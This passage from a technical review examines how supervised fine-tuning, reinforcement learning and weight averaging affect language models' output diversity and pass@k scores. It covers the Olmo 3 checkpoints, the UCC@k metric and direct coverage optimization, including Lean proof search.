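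At the best checkpoint, the four practical samplers are within half a point of one another, but all fall far below the ideal, by 19 points at k = 2 and 14 at k = 8. Overtraining has a much smaller effect here. With temperature as the only setting, the last checkpoint scores 2.3 points below the best one at k = 8. Llama-3-8B's pass@256 drops by about 20 points, but that measure also allows far more tries, and a loss of variety can lower the score more at larger k.

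Reaching the ideal would take far more than k samples. With k = 1, it amounts to a majority vote over an unlimited number of samples, and for larger k it adds the next most common answers. A user could approximate it by drawing perhaps 100 solutions and submitting the k most common final answers. This makes sense if sampling is easy but checking an answer is difficult or restricted, as in a contest that limits submissions. It helps little if sampling is the main constraint. The comparison does show that the correct answer is often among the model's most probable answers but doesn't appear in the first few samples.

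### A weaker effect with long solutions

These results all come from small models trained and tested on the same kind of problem. Dang and colleagues also tried a setting closer to a general reasoning model's. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct for five epochs on OpenThoughts-114k, a collection of mathematics, science and programming questions with solutions written by the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. They tested it on the 30 AIME problems from 2024.

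Pass@1 rose steadily throughout training. Pass@16 and pass@32 also rose, quickly at first and then more slowly, but the proportion of distinct answers declined. Averaging the final checkpoint with the one from epoch 3, where the slowdown began, again improved both pass@1 and pass@k.

Several things could explain the milder effect. The training questions were far more varied than reworded school problems, and the test came from a different source. The model also started from an instruction-tuned version and may still have been learning to reason at length when training ended. The experiment used only 30 test problems with 40 samples each, which is too few to separate these explanations. A slowdown in pass@k is also hard to interpret, because some slowing would occur even without a loss of variety, as more problems become solvable and fewer remain to be gained.

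### Tests of weight averaging by other groups

Other groups have found similar benefits, mostly by moving a finished chat model's weights partway back towards an earlier version. *Hindsight Merging* (Veselovsky, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) combines fine-tuned models with earlier checkpoints and reports that pass@10 on a programming benchmark rose by 20 to 50% relative to the instruction-tuned models. *Timber* (2025) partly reverts Llama and Qwen chat models towards their pretrained versions, using a more selective rule than a plain average. This improved the chat models on a range of benchmarks, and the paper attributes much of the gain to higher pass@k. These results extend the idea to code and to other training recipes, although chat models have usually had other training in addition to SFT.

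A plain average may not be the best way to restore lost variety. In *Not All Layers Need Tuning*, Zhang, Wang and Soh (2026) compared it with completely restoring some of the model's layers, the successive stages that process text. They suspected that only some layers were responsible for the loss. To find them, they asked the model for, say, a random digit from 0 to 5, and looked for the block of neighbouring layers whose restoration spread the probabilities most evenly while keeping the replies valid. In Llama-3.1-8B, they found a block of six of the 32 layers, near the middle.

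They then tested three models on GSM8K, with 100 problems for each.

| Model | Score | Chat model | Weighted average | Layers restored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | pass@1 | 4.5% | 13.6% | 15.4% |
| | pass@64 | 66.3% | 80.0% | 94.7% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | pass@1 | 7.4% | 28.0% | 32.2% |
| | pass@64 | 72.6% | 76.8% | 90.5% |
| Gemma-2-9B | pass@1 | 1.1% | 8.3% | 21.2% |
| | pass@64 | 26.3% | 44.2% | 84.2% |

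The chat models score so low because the researchers chose, for each model, problems that its chat version got wrong under greedy decoding. This selection exaggerates the benefit of both repairs. Almost any change to a model will help on problems chosen because the model failed them, and the test leaves out the problems it used to get right, where the change could do harm. The test therefore can't show that pass@1 would rise on GSM8K as a whole.

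The comparison between the two repairs is fairer, since the researchers didn't use either when selecting problems. Restoring layers did better than averaging at every number of tries. But Zhang and colleagues also set the averaging proportions with the random-character task, which put 85% of the weight on the pretrained model for Llama and 90% for Gemma. Another proportion might have suited arithmetic better, so averaging could still be a strong competitor despite the results in the table.

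Hu and colleagues blended pretrained and instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 3, Qwen2.5 and Llama-3.1-8B. They did not measure pass@k, but their results may help explain why averaging might raise it. For the Gemma models, instruction tuning raised average confidence on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, from around 40% to over 90% without a matching rise in accuracy. Blending removed much of this excess confidence. A Llama blend with 70% of its weight on the instruction-tuned version scored 33.0% on GPQA, against 31.5% for the pretrained model and 29.1% for the instruction-tuned one. Its calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy, was 0.065, compared with 0.320 for the instruction-tuned model.

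GPQA has only a few hundred questions, so the lead of 1.5 points over the pretrained model could be chance. The change in calibration is too large to be chance. Averaging reduced confidence without reducing accuracy, which fits the explanation that excess confidence makes a model repeat the same answer across its tries. On another benchmark, MMLU-Pro, the best blends for the 12- and 27-billion-parameter Gemma models beat the instruction-tuned versions by more than 4 points, while smaller models gained little. Part of the larger models' gain is a recovery of accuracy lost in instruction tuning, which had lowered the 12-billion-parameter model's score from 42.4% to 39.8%.

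Moving a model back towards its pretrained version can also undo training that the developer wants to keep. Hu and colleagues found that toxic output increased as the blend got closer to the pretrained model, although no blend was less safe than the pretrained model itself. Dang and colleagues average with an early fine-tuned checkpoint instead, which may reduce this risk if that checkpoint has already learned the desired behaviour.

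Equal weighting is not a safe default for every pair of models. *The Thinking Spectrum* (2025) merges models that answer directly with versions that reason at length first. For a 30-billion-parameter pair, most of the improvement on AIME 2024 came as the share of the reasoning model rose from 0.60 to 0.63, so an equal average would have missed it. The paper suggests that merging works like going back to an intermediate checkpoint. If that were all it did, merging would have no advantage over early stopping, but in Dang and colleagues' experiments the average did better than stopping early. The two findings may differ because of how far apart the merged models were.

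The benefit may also be specific to models trained by SFT. *OPDArena* (2026) scaled the weight change from training in five base models by factors from 0 (the base model) to 2 (twice the change). After SFT, the best balance between the trained task and other tasks was between the base and trained models. After reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, it was beyond the trained model, so moving back toward the base model would have been the wrong correction. These experiments measured accuracy rather than pass@k.

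*Consolidating RLVR Capabilities Across Domains* (2026) merged specialist models, each trained with reinforcement learning in a different subject. The merged model's single-answer accuracy improved, but the researchers detected no increase in the range of problems it could solve with many tries. They attribute the improvement to a higher probability of solutions that the base model could already reach. Merging in an early checkpoint can restore variety that later training removed, but specialists that have all narrowed in their own subjects may have little variety left to contribute.

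## Olmo 3: where a full training pipeline loses diversity, and what pass@k misses

Chat models usually go through several kinds of training after pretraining. Most developers release only the final model, so outsiders can't tell which kind of training narrowed its answers. For its Olmo 3 model family, the Allen Institute for AI also published the training data and a checkpoint from every stage. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) uses 13 of these checkpoints, each with 7 billion parameters, to find out where in training the models lose diversity.

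### Three training lines from one base model

The 13 checkpoints are the base model and its descendants in three training lines, called Think, Instruct and RL-Zero.

The Think models write out long reasoning before they answer. Their training begins with two epochs of SFT on about 2.3 million examples. *Olmo 3* (2025), the developers' report, states that the reasoning models QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1 wrote most of the reference answers, with up to 16 per prompt in mathematics and code. The second stage is direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on pairs of answers to make the better one more likely relative to the worse one. The last stage is reinforcement learning with a variant of GRPO.

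The Instruct models answer directly. They go through the same three stages, but their SFT starts from the Think line's SFT checkpoint instead of the base model. This SFT stage uses about 2.2 million examples without written-out reasoning, from a wider range of sources that includes GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4.1. For the six RL-Zero models, the developers skipped SFT and DPO and applied reinforcement learning to the base model.

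Karouzos and colleagues sampled 16 answers per prompt at T = 0.6 on 15 tasks, including arithmetic, programming, summaries, stories and questions about contested values. They removed the Think models' reasoning and compared only the final answers. Their main measure is semantic diversity, which they compute from embeddings much as Dang and colleagues did. It is close to 0 when all the answers mean the same thing.

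They also report the Vendi score, which uses the same comparisons to calculate an effective number of different answers. It is 1 if all 16 answers are identical and 16 if they are all unrelated. The formula is exp(−Σ λᵢ log λᵢ), where the λᵢ are the eigenvalues of the pairwise similarity matrix divided by 16. Two further measures compare the answers' wording and check whether the answers contradict one another.

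### Where the diversity fell

The changes below are percentages of the base model's semantic diversity, averaged over the 15 tasks.

| Training line | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Kept at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62% | −4% | +4% | 38% |
| Instruct | −38% | −23% | −5% | 34% |
| RL-Zero | – | – | −7% | 93% |

By the Vendi score, the base model's 16 answers were equivalent to about 3.4 different ones, compared with about 1.8 for the final Think and Instruct models. The base model's answers are even more varied at its recommended temperature, T = 1, so the choice of temperature doesn't explain the drop.

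Variety in wording often rose even as variety in meaning fell. On story prompts, semantic diversity fell from 0.54 for the base model to 0.20 for the final Think model, while the score for varied word sequences rose from 0.23 to 0.80. The Think model told more similar stories in more varied words. GPT-4.1 mini preferred its stories to the base model's 97% of the time.

The −38% figure for Instruct is relative to the base model. Instruct's SFT began with a model that had already lost 62% of the base model's diversity, so this second round of SFT raised diversity from 38% of the base level to 62%. Supervised fine-tuning on different data can therefore undo part of an earlier loss.

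RL-Zero's 93% also needs a caveat, because a model that behaves much like the base model will naturally keep most of its variety. The RL-Zero models answered 50 to 61% of GSM8K problems correctly in one try, close to the base model's 56% and far below Think's 93%.

### Two teachers or many

Karouzos and colleagues attribute the pattern to where the training answers came from. Cross-entropy training teaches a model to reproduce the distribution of answers in its data. If two similar reasoning models wrote most of those answers, the data contain only a narrow range of the possible answers, and the model learns to stay within that range. DPO then removes little diversity from Think, because both answers in each pair are close to what the model already writes. Instruct's answers are still varied before DPO, so DPO can remove more of their diversity.

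This differs from the overtraining in the Llama and Gemma experiments. Olmo 3's developers stopped SFT after two epochs, and many prompts came with several reference answers, so repeating a single reference is unlikely to be the main cause. If the training data itself lacks variety, a model can fit it perfectly and still give narrow answers. Early stopping would then help less, because the loss on held-out examples from the same two teachers could keep improving. *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* similarly concludes that SFT pulls models towards fine-tuning data with less variety than the pretraining text, and finds that the problem gets worse in larger models.

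Weight averaging did not prevent the loss either. The Think line's SFT checkpoint is a weighted average of two checkpoints, which the developers trained with different learning rates. But both were finished models, so this does not test Dang and colleagues' method, which mixes in an early checkpoint.

The comparison between Think and Instruct can't isolate the effect of the number of teachers. Instruct's SFT data also came from different teachers, left out the reasoning and added examples of using software tools. Its DPO data and starting point differed too, and further training on almost any new data might restore some diversity to a model that has lost it. The developers chose Instruct's starting point because, in a trial, it raised the model's average benchmark score from 44.5 to 47.8. Each line also had only one training run.

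A cleaner experiment would fine-tune the same base model on the same prompts, with answers from two teachers in one run and from many in another. Karouzos and colleagues leave such tests to future work, but they advise developers who value variety to avoid using only one or two teachers. The advice is plausible, but in their own results broader SFT data seems to have only postponed the loss of variety. Instruct had far more variety than Think after SFT, but slightly less by the end of training.

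### Switching the reasoning off

Karouzos and colleagues tested whether Think's answers are alike because the model reasons its way to the same conclusion each time. They began each response with an empty reasoning section, which made the model answer immediately. On GSM8K, the final Think model's accuracy fell from 93% to 75%, but its semantic diversity hardly changed, going from 0.051 to 0.052, compared with 0.172 for the base model. On geometry problems from MATH, diversity fell from 0.122 to 0.089. They conclude that the narrowing lies in the model's weights and that switching off the reasoning does not restore diversity on any task.

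Their results for summaries contradict the second half of that conclusion. Without reasoning, diversity rose by 80% or more on all three summarisation tasks. For summaries of Reddit posts, it rose from 0.161 to 0.323, close to the base model's 0.353. But the summaries also got worse. GPT-4.1 mini preferred 38% of the model's Reddit summaries to the reference summaries with reasoning, and only 12.5% without it, so much of the added variety may come from bad summaries. The conclusion holds better for mathematics and code. Even there, the model's behaviour is imperfect evidence of how it normally behaves, because the developers had not trained it to answer with an empty reasoning section.

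Because the study compared only final answers, it also can't show whether the reasoning became less varied. Two runs of a Think model can reason differently and then produce the same written solution. The base model has no separate reasoning section, so all its working counted towards its diversity. On mathematics problems, this difference may exaggerate Think's loss of diversity.

### Wrong answers and correct answers

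As with Gemma, some of the lost variety may reflect fewer mistakes, and losing that part doesn't hurt the user. Karouzos and colleagues therefore measured diversity twice on the tasks with checkable answers, once among all 16 answers and once among the correct ones, using only problems with at least two correct answers. Dividing the fall in diversity among correct answers by the fall among all answers gives the share of the loss that remains when wrong answers are excluded. The table shows this share, calculated from their published averages for the base model and the final Instruct model.

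| Task | Base, all answers | Instruct, all answers | Base, correct only | Instruct, correct only | Share of loss that remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.172 | 0.078 | 0.135 | 0.074 | 65% |
| MATH algebra | 0.146 | 0.057 | 0.119 | 0.057 | 70% |
| MATH geometry | 0.198 | 0.101 | 0.145 | 0.087 | 60% |
| MBPP (short programs) | 0.291 | 0.069 | 0.196 | 0.058 | 62% |
| IFEval (formatting instructions) | 0.349 | 0.154 | 0.333 | 0.155 | 91% |
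| HumanEval (Python functions) | 0.411 | 0.093 | 0.123 | 0.091 | 10% |

For Think, the same calculation gives 65 to 71% on the mathematics tasks and MBPP, and 95% on IFEval. So on most of these tasks, more than half of the diversity loss comes from correct answers becoming more alike.

The paper's text gives somewhat lower shares for mathematics (57 to 64%) and IFEval (83%), and a very different share for MBPP (38%). The MBPP figure matches the share that disappears along with the wrong answers, so the two may have been swapped.

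HumanEval seems to be the exception, with nearly all the lost variety coming from wrong answers, but the evidence is weak. The base model solved only about 23 of the 164 problems within 16 tries, so the average variety of its correct answers is based on very few problems. The paper's scores for the base model also conflict. One table lists an average accuracy of 18% and another lists a pass@16 of 14%, but pass@16 cannot be lower than average accuracy.

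### Why pass@k can hold steady while diversity falls

On GSM8K, the final Think model kept only 30% of the base model's semantic diversity, but all 13 models had a pass@16 between 94% and 97%. The scores are this close partly because 16 tries are plenty for school arithmetic. A model that solves a problem 30% of the time will solve it within 16 tries 99.7% of the time, so raising its success rate per try to 93% barely changes pass@16.

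The other reason would remain on harder problems. For a single problem, pass@k depends on p and k alone. If two models each solve a problem 30% of the time, they have the same pass@k for every k, even if one always writes the same correct solution and the other writes thirty different ones. Dragoi and colleagues give the corresponding formula for a whole test set. Let G(τ) be the share of problems with a success rate of at least τ. Then

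pass@k = ∫₀¹ k(1 − τ)^(k−1) G(τ) dτ

At k = 1, every threshold τ counts equally. At k = 16, 90% of the weight falls on thresholds below 0.134, so the score depends mostly on how many problems the model solves at least occasionally. The formula has no term for differences among correct answers.

Narrowing the range of a model's answers lowers pass@k only when it makes correct answers less likely on problems where they are already rare. That happened to Llama-3-8B, which came to assign high probability to wrong answers. In Olmo 3, training mostly moved probability towards correct answers, and on most tasks pass@16 rose as diversity fell.

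| Task | Diversity kept by Think | Base pass@16 | Think pass@16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH algebra | 43% | 75.6% | 78.8% |
| MATH geometry | 62% | 50.3% | 59.7% |
| MBPP | 31% | 54.0% | 58.0% |
| IFEval | 56% | 74.1% | 91.7% |
| TruthfulQA | 21% | 28.5% | 19.3% |

TruthfulQA's questions each invite a common misconception. If a model settles on it, further tries repeat it, much as Llama's did. The other tasks might still show a decline with more tries, since 16 is far fewer than the 256 at which Llama's loss was clear.

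Equal pass@1 doesn't guarantee equal pass@k either. On MATH algebra, the RL-Zero model trained for mathematics and the Think model without reasoning both had a pass@1 of about 49%. The RL-Zero model reached 79.2% at pass@16 and gained 15 points from majority vote, while the Think model reached 68.2% and gained 7. Karouzos and colleagues point out that the RL-Zero model's correct answers were twice as varied, but a majority vote counts only final answers, so that variety can't have helped the vote directly. A better explanation is that the Think model was more likely to repeat the same wrong answer.

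### Two training methods that moved diversity in opposite directions

Olmo 3's training lines differ in so many ways that they make a poor test of what pass@k can detect. *What pass@k Cannot Measure* provides a more controlled test by training a single model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, with different methods on 1,500 GSM8K problems, selected because the model solved them in one to seven of eight tries.

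The team trained models with GRPO and with rejection-sampling fine-tuning, which draws eight answers per problem, keeps the shortest correct one and trains on it with cross-entropy loss. A third version added a penalty to rejection-sampling fine-tuning for moving away from the starting model. The team ran each version three times and tested the resulting models on 100 new GSM8K problems, with 32 answers to each.

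| Training method | Change in distinct final answers per problem | pass@1 | pass@8 | pass@32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | −1.30 | 63.4% | 91.4% | 96.9% |
| Rejection sampling | +0.56 | 57.1% | 91.0% | 97.2% |
| Rejection sampling with penalty | +0.52 | 57.4% | 90.8% | 96.7% |

GRPO reduced the number of distinct answers in all three runs, and rejection sampling increased it in all six. Entropy over next tokens and over final answers also fell with GRPO and rose with rejection sampling. The two methods did not differ clearly in pass@8 or pass@32, but GRPO had the higher pass@1.

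Most of the difference in distinct answers is again a by-product of accuracy. When the team compared equal numbers of wrong answers per problem, 87% of GRPO's were distinct, against 89 to 90% for rejection sampling. The 15% gap in the wording of correct solutions is better evidence of lost diversity. GRPO's solutions were longer, which makes repeated phrases more likely, but the gap was still 14% after the team cut all solutions to the same length. This comparison measures phrasing, so the methods of solution may have differed less.

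Compared with the starting model, GRPO raised pass@1 on GSM8K by about 5 points, while rejection sampling lowered it by 1 or 2. On 100 of the hardest MATH problems, with 16 answers to each, the starting model had the highest average score at every k. Rejection sampling scored 3 to 3.5 points lower at k = 1, 2 and 4, gaps too large to be explained by chance. GRPO scored 0.7 points lower at k = 1 and 3.7 lower at k = 16, but these gaps could be due to chance. The models that became more varied therefore did not become better at solving hard problems in many tries.

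These are small experiments on one small model, and the methods differ in more than one respect. For example, GRPO learns from both correct and wrong answers, while rejection sampling discards the wrong ones. The direction of the effect may not carry over to other models. The paper cites work by Kim and colleagues in which GRPO raised token entropy in two models with 7 to 8 billion parameters.

Training on a model's own answers doesn't always increase variety either. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) studies a method in which a copy of the model is given a correct sampled answer and then scores the original model's attempts token by token. The copy gives higher scores to attempts that resemble that answer, which is usually one of the model's common ones, so training makes common solutions more likely and equally correct rare ones less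 likely. Pass@1 matched or exceeded that of ordinary reinforcement learning, but extra attempts added less, so in this case pass@k did reflect the loss of variety.

### Counting distinct correct solutions

Someone who needs a single valid proof loses nothing if the model always finds the same one. Someone who wants alternative proofs, or programs that won't all fail in the same way, needs a score that counts them. Lee, Lyou and colleagues (2026), in *QUATRO*, propose one called UCC@k, short for unique correct count. It sorts the correct answers among n samples into clusters of similar solutions and estimates how many clusters a user would find in k draws:

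UCC@k = Σ [1 − C(n − sⱼ, k) / C(n, k)]

Here sⱼ is the number of answers in cluster j. Each term is the usual pass@k estimate, except that success means drawing an answer from that cluster. If 4 of 10 answers are correct and k = 5, pass@5 is 0.98 regardless of how similar the correct answers are. UCC@5 is also 0.98 if all four are in one cluster, but 1.56 if they form two clusters of two.

The two scores can differ widely. Lee and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B with several reinforcement learning algorithms and drew 256 answers to each problem in MATH500. GRPO and a related algorithm, GPG, had nearly the same pass@256, at 90.0% and 90.4%, but their UCC@256 scores were 16 and 73.

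The clusters depend on shared vocabulary, so two write-ups of one method can count as different solutions, and a score of 73 doesn't mean that the model knew 73 ways to solve a typical problem. A different similarity threshold would also change the score. Surface measures can also miss sameness that a reader would notice. *Rethinking Post-training Diversity Collapse* found that the emotional arcs and openings of stories became less varied after training, even with methods designed to preserve diversity. The developers of those methods had judged them by wording and embeddings.

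## Direct coverage optimization: a loss built for a known number of samples

If a user has a reliable checker and knows roughly how many answers they will draw, a developer can build that number into the training loss. Chen, Raventós and colleagues call their version direct coverage optimization, because pass@k is also called coverage. In their experiments, it limited Llama-3-8B's confidence.

### From pass@N to a training loss

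Let p be the probability that the model gives to the reference answer, and let N be the training budget, the number of draws the loss assumes. Cross-entropy is −log p. The new loss replaces p with the probability that the reference answer appears at least once in N draws:

loss = −log(1 − (1 − p)^N)

At N = 1 this loss is ordinary cross-entropy. Training requires no extra sampling when the answer is short, because the model's token probabilities give p exactly.

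The series that *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* applies to cross-entropy also shows what changes here:

−log(1 − (1 − p)^N) = (1 − p)^N + (1 − p)^(2N)/2 + (1 − p)^(3N)/3 + …

The terms of the new loss are the chances of failing in N, 2N, 3N and so on tries. Cross-entropy has a term for every number of tries, starting with one. The new loss has no terms for fewer than N tries, so training can bring it close to zero while the model still usually fails in one try.

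Training changes the weights according to the gradient, which gives the direction and size of the change that each example calls for. Differentiating with respect to p gives −1/p for cross-entropy and −N(1 − p)^(N−1) / (1 − (1 − p)^N) for the new loss. Dividing the second by the first gives a factor that Chen, Raventós and colleagues call F:

F = N p (1 − p)^(N−1) / (1 − (1 − p)^N)

The gradient of the new loss is F times the cross-entropy gradient, so each example pushes the weights in the same direction as cross-entropy would, but less strongly. Calculating F adds almost no compute to training.

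The numerator of F is the probability that exactly one of N draws gives the reference answer, and the denominator is the probability that at least one does. So F is the probability that the answer appears only once, given that it appears at all. When the answer would normally appear several times, F is small, and raising the answer's probability further does little for pass@N.

### Why learning stops near p = 1/N

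The table shows how the two losses treat a reference answer as its probability rises, with N = 256.

| p | Chance of appearing in 256 draws | Cross-entropy | New loss | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 2.5% | 9.21 | 3.68 | 0.99 |
| 1/256 (0.0039) | 63% | 5.55 | 0.46 | 0.58 |
| 5/256 (0.0195) | 99.4% | 3.94 | 0.006 | 0.03 |
| 0.05 | over 99.999% | 3.00 | 0.000002 | 0.00003 |

At p = 0.0001, training is almost the same as with cross-entropy. At p = 1/256, the answer appears once in 256 draws on average, and the gradient is a little over half its size under cross-entropy. By p = 0.05, the gradient has practically vanished, although a single try would still fail 19 times out of 20. For large N, F depends almost entirely on the product Np, so doubling N halves the probability at which learning slows down.

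The logarithm in the loss lets the model keep learning from the hardest examples, whose answers it would almost never find in 256 tries. Maximising pass@N itself would multiply the cross-entropy gradient by N p (1 − p)^(N−1), which is only 0.025 at N = 256 and p = 0.0001. Taking the logarithm divides this factor by pass@N, which raises it to 0.99.

Training less on an example helps only on new problems, where a model trained to be certain is often certain of a wrong answer. Direct coverage optimization works much like early stopping applied to each example separately, because the model soon stops learning from easy examples and continues with hard ones. This fits the team's finding that easy problems were the first to harm pass@256. Late in the first epoch of a cross-entropy run, they calculated F for problems the model had not yet trained on, and F was lower for the easier difficulty levels.

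When F is small for most examples, a batch of 64 may contain only a few that still affect the weights, so in the MATH experiments the team replaced every example whose F was below 0.3. With N = 256, this removes an example once p exceeds about 0.008, at which point the model would already find the answer within 256 tries about 87% of the time. The method therefore works partly by selecting training examples. *TailSFT* (Malladi, Jelassi and colleagues, 2026) likewise describes the loss as a soft filter, and points out that it ignores how probable an answer was before fine-tuning.

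### Matching the training budget to the test budget

Chen, Raventós and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B on MATH for four epochs, with cross-entropy and with the direct coverage optimization loss at several values of N. The models again wrote only a final answer. With N = 256, confidence in the greedy answer rose far less than with cross-entropy, and the larger N was, the less it rose.

For each test budget k, the best model was one trained with N close to k. The cross-entropy model did poorly at large k, and the models trained for large N did poorly at small k. The same pattern held for the 70-billion-parameter model on MATH and the smaller model on AIME 2024.

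The cross-entropy model in this comparison trained for all four epochs, although its pass@256 was highest after the first. A developer who cared about large k would have stopped training after that first epoch, so the comparison overstates the new loss's advantage over cross-entropy with early stopping.

Ousherovitch and Tewari (2026), in *Compute Aligned Training*, repeated the test with another model, Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2. They trained on 5,000 MATH problems, again using only the final answers, and tested on 500. They trained every model with cross-entropy for two epochs, then with either cross-entropy or the new loss for three more.

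| Training loss | pass@1 | pass@4 | pass@8 | pass@16 | pass@32 | pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 15.8% | 29.6% | 37.9% | 46.3% | 53.7% | 59.8% |
| N = 4 | 15.2% | 30.5% | 39.9% | 49.2% | 57.5% | 63.8% |
| N = 16 | 14.5% | 30.1% | 40.3% | 50.9% | 59.8% | 66.2% |
| N = 64 | 13.5% | 28.5% | 38.7% | 49.4% | 59.3% | 67.6% |

Training for 64 tries raised pass@64 by 7.8 points and lowered pass@1 by 2.3. The standard errors are about 2 points for most scores and 1.6 for pass@1. Even if the two pass@64 scores are treated as independent, the gain is about two and a half times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The drop in pass@1 is less certain, but it grows steadily as N, the number of tries trained for, rises, as the theory predicts.

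The method inherently sacrifices some pass@1, because training stops raising a correct answer's probability once N samples would probably include it. Updates that help with hard problems can also interfere with easier ones. *Prompt Interference in LLM Post-Training* (2026) analyses this conflict.

A developer rarely knows k exactly, but in these results a wrong guess lowers the score only slightly. The model trained with N = 16 is within 1.5 points of the best score at every test budget from 1 to 64. Most of the differences between neighbouring values of N are too small to distinguish from chance.

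Ousherovitch and Tewari also tried to predict, without training anything, the k at which one training budget would overtake another. They plotted F against p for each budget and compared the curves for N and k by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two curves have the same shape. By this measure, N = 4 should overtake cross-entropy at k = 2, N = 16 should overtake N = 4 at k = 8, and N = 64 should overtake N = 16 at k = 32. The first two predictions match the table. The third crossing came slightly later than predicted, between k = 32 and k = 64.

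Each predicted crossing is the geometric mean of the two training budgets (for example, √(16 × 64) = 32), which suggests choosing the N closest to k on a logarithmic scale. The agreement is encouraging but weak evidence for the similarity measure. The calculation weights all values of p between 0 and 1 equally, whereas most competition answers have very low probabilities. The models' scores also differ by less than a point near the crossings.

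### Proofs found one step at a time

A loss based on pass@k suits formal proofs because a proof assistant can check every attempt. Chen, Raventós and colleagues used the proof assistant Lean, in which a proof is a series of commands called tactics. The model reads the current state of the proof and proposes a tactic. If the tactic is valid, Lean applies it and returns the new state. An attempt fails at its first invalid tactic.

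The team fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on proofs from Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics. They tested it on 2,000 other Mathlib theorems and on MiniF2F, a collection of formalised competition problems, with 4,000 attempts at each.

The most direct approach treats the whole proof as one answer, so p is the product of the probabilities of its tactics. With N = 4,000, this solved 38.7% of MiniF2F, compared with 37.4% for cross-entropy. One likely reason for the small gain is that a single F covers the whole proof. If one tactic is very improbable, F stays close to 1, and training keeps raising the probability of tactics the model is already sure of.

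The step-wise version calculates F separately for each tactic, with a smaller budget, N_eff. Training mostly stops raising a tactic's probability once it is somewhat above 1/N_eff. This leaves roughly N_eff tactics that the model is likely to try at each point, so the search branches about that many ways.

A wider search can find less obvious tactics, but it is less likely to complete a long proof. If each correct tactic has probability 1/N_eff, a proof of L steps has probability N_eff^(−L), and the user needs about N_eff^L attempts to find it. The second column of the table gives the longest proof for which about 4,000 attempts would be enough.

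| Training | Proof length in reach | Mathlib | MiniF2F |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy (N_eff = 1) | – | 55.6% | 37.4% |
| N_eff = 4 | 6 steps | 56.4% | 39.0% |
| N_eff = 8 | 4 steps | 56.1% | 39.5% |
| N_eff = 16 | 3 steps | 56.5% | 37.0% |
| N_eff = 32 | 2 steps | 55.8% | 37.4% |
| All five models, 20,000 attempts in total | – | 62.2% | 43.6% |
| Cross-entropy, 20,000 attempts | – | 57.0% | 39.5% |

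Half of the training proofs had at most two steps, while the average was 4.2, so a few were much longer. These lengths explain why N_eff should be much smaller than the total number of attempts, but they are only a rough guide because a trained model's confidence can vary from step to step.

No single width helped much. The largest gain on Mathlib was 0.9 points, which is less than the standard error of a score on 2,000 theorems. The effect of the test budget is clearer. A wide search is wasteful when the user can make only a few attempts. With 16 attempts per theorem, the model trained with N_eff = 32 solved 26.1% of the Mathlib problems, compared with 30.0% for cross-entropy, but with 4,000 attempts it had caught up.

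The larger gain came from using all five models together, with 4,000 attempts from each. Together they solved 62.2% of the Mathlib theorems and 43.6% of MiniF2F, while the cross-entropy model with the same total of 20,000 attempts solved 57.0% and 39.5%. With only 1,000 attempts each, 5,000 in total, the five models solved 59.0% of the Mathlib theorems, still more than the cross-entropy model solved with 20,000.

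Chen, Raventós and colleagues attribute this gain to the different search widths, since a narrow search suits long proofs and a wide one suits short proofs with an unexpected step. That is plausible, but any five separately trained models would fail on somewhat different theorems. Comparing the result with five cross-entropy models trained from different random seeds would show how much of the gain comes from varying N_eff.

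The team also ran one round of expert iteration, in which the models attempted theorems that had no proof in the training data and then trained on the proofs they found. After this round, the cross-entropy model solved 58.6% of the Mathlib test theorems with 4,000 attempts, the N_eff = 16 model solved 60.1%, and the five models together solved 64.8%. Combining the models therefore still helped after further training.

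### When the model writes out its reasoning

The loss depends on the probability of the correct final answer. If the model writes out its reasoning first, this probability is a sum over every line of reasoning that leads to the answer, which has too many terms to compute. The probability of the one reference solution is easy to compute but much too low to use instead. A solution of 100 tokens with an average (geometric mean) probability of 0.8 per token has a probability of 2 × 10⁻¹⁰, even if the model reaches the right answer half the time. Using this value with N = 64 would make F practically 1, so training would be no different from training with cross-entropy.

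Chen, Raventós and colleagues therefore estimate p by sampling. During training, the model writes 64 solutions to each problem, and the share that reach the correct answer goes into the formula for F. They also discard problems whose F is below 0.01, which for N = 64 are those the model solves more than about one time in ten. The update still uses the cross-entropy gradient of the single reference solution. The samples determine how strongly the model learns from that solution, but correct samples don't become training examples themselves.

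The team tested this approximate version on Llama-3-8B with full MATH solutions.

| Epoch | Loss | pass@1 | pass@16 | pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Cross-entropy | 4.3% | 30.2% | 51.2% |
| 1 | Approximate version, N = 64 | 5.0% | 34.2% | 55.3% |
| 3 | Cross-entropy | 9.0% | 41.6% | 61.7% |
| 3 | Approximate version, N = 64 | 8.3% | 42.6% | 63.1% |
| 5 | Cross-entropy | 9.9% | 40.9% | 60.9% |
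| 5 | Approximate version, N = 64 | 7.8% | 42.8% | 64.3% |

After five epochs, pass@64 was 3.4 points higher than with cross-entropy and pass@1 was 2.1 points lower. The reported standard errors are 0.6 points for the two pass@64 scores and 0.1 for pass@1. The model's confidence in its most common final answer also rose less. This supports the overconfidence explanation in a setting closer to how people use reasoning models.

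With early stopping, cross-entropy's best pass@64 was 61.7%, after the third epoch, which shrinks the new loss's advantage to 2.6 points. Training with the new loss also discards solved problems, so it makes fewer weight updates in each pass through the data. Less training probably doesn't explain the gain, since cross-entropy scored lower at all three checkpoints.

The gain requires much more computation. For a batch of 128 problems, the team estimates that generating 64 solutions to each takes about ten times as much computation as the weight update. Discarding problems adds to this, because the model must attempt more of them to fill a batch. Reinforcement learning also samples solutions during training, so a developer with enough computing power for one method probably has enough for the other. But much of the appeal of SFT is that it avoids this sampling.

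### A general rule for other ways of using the samples

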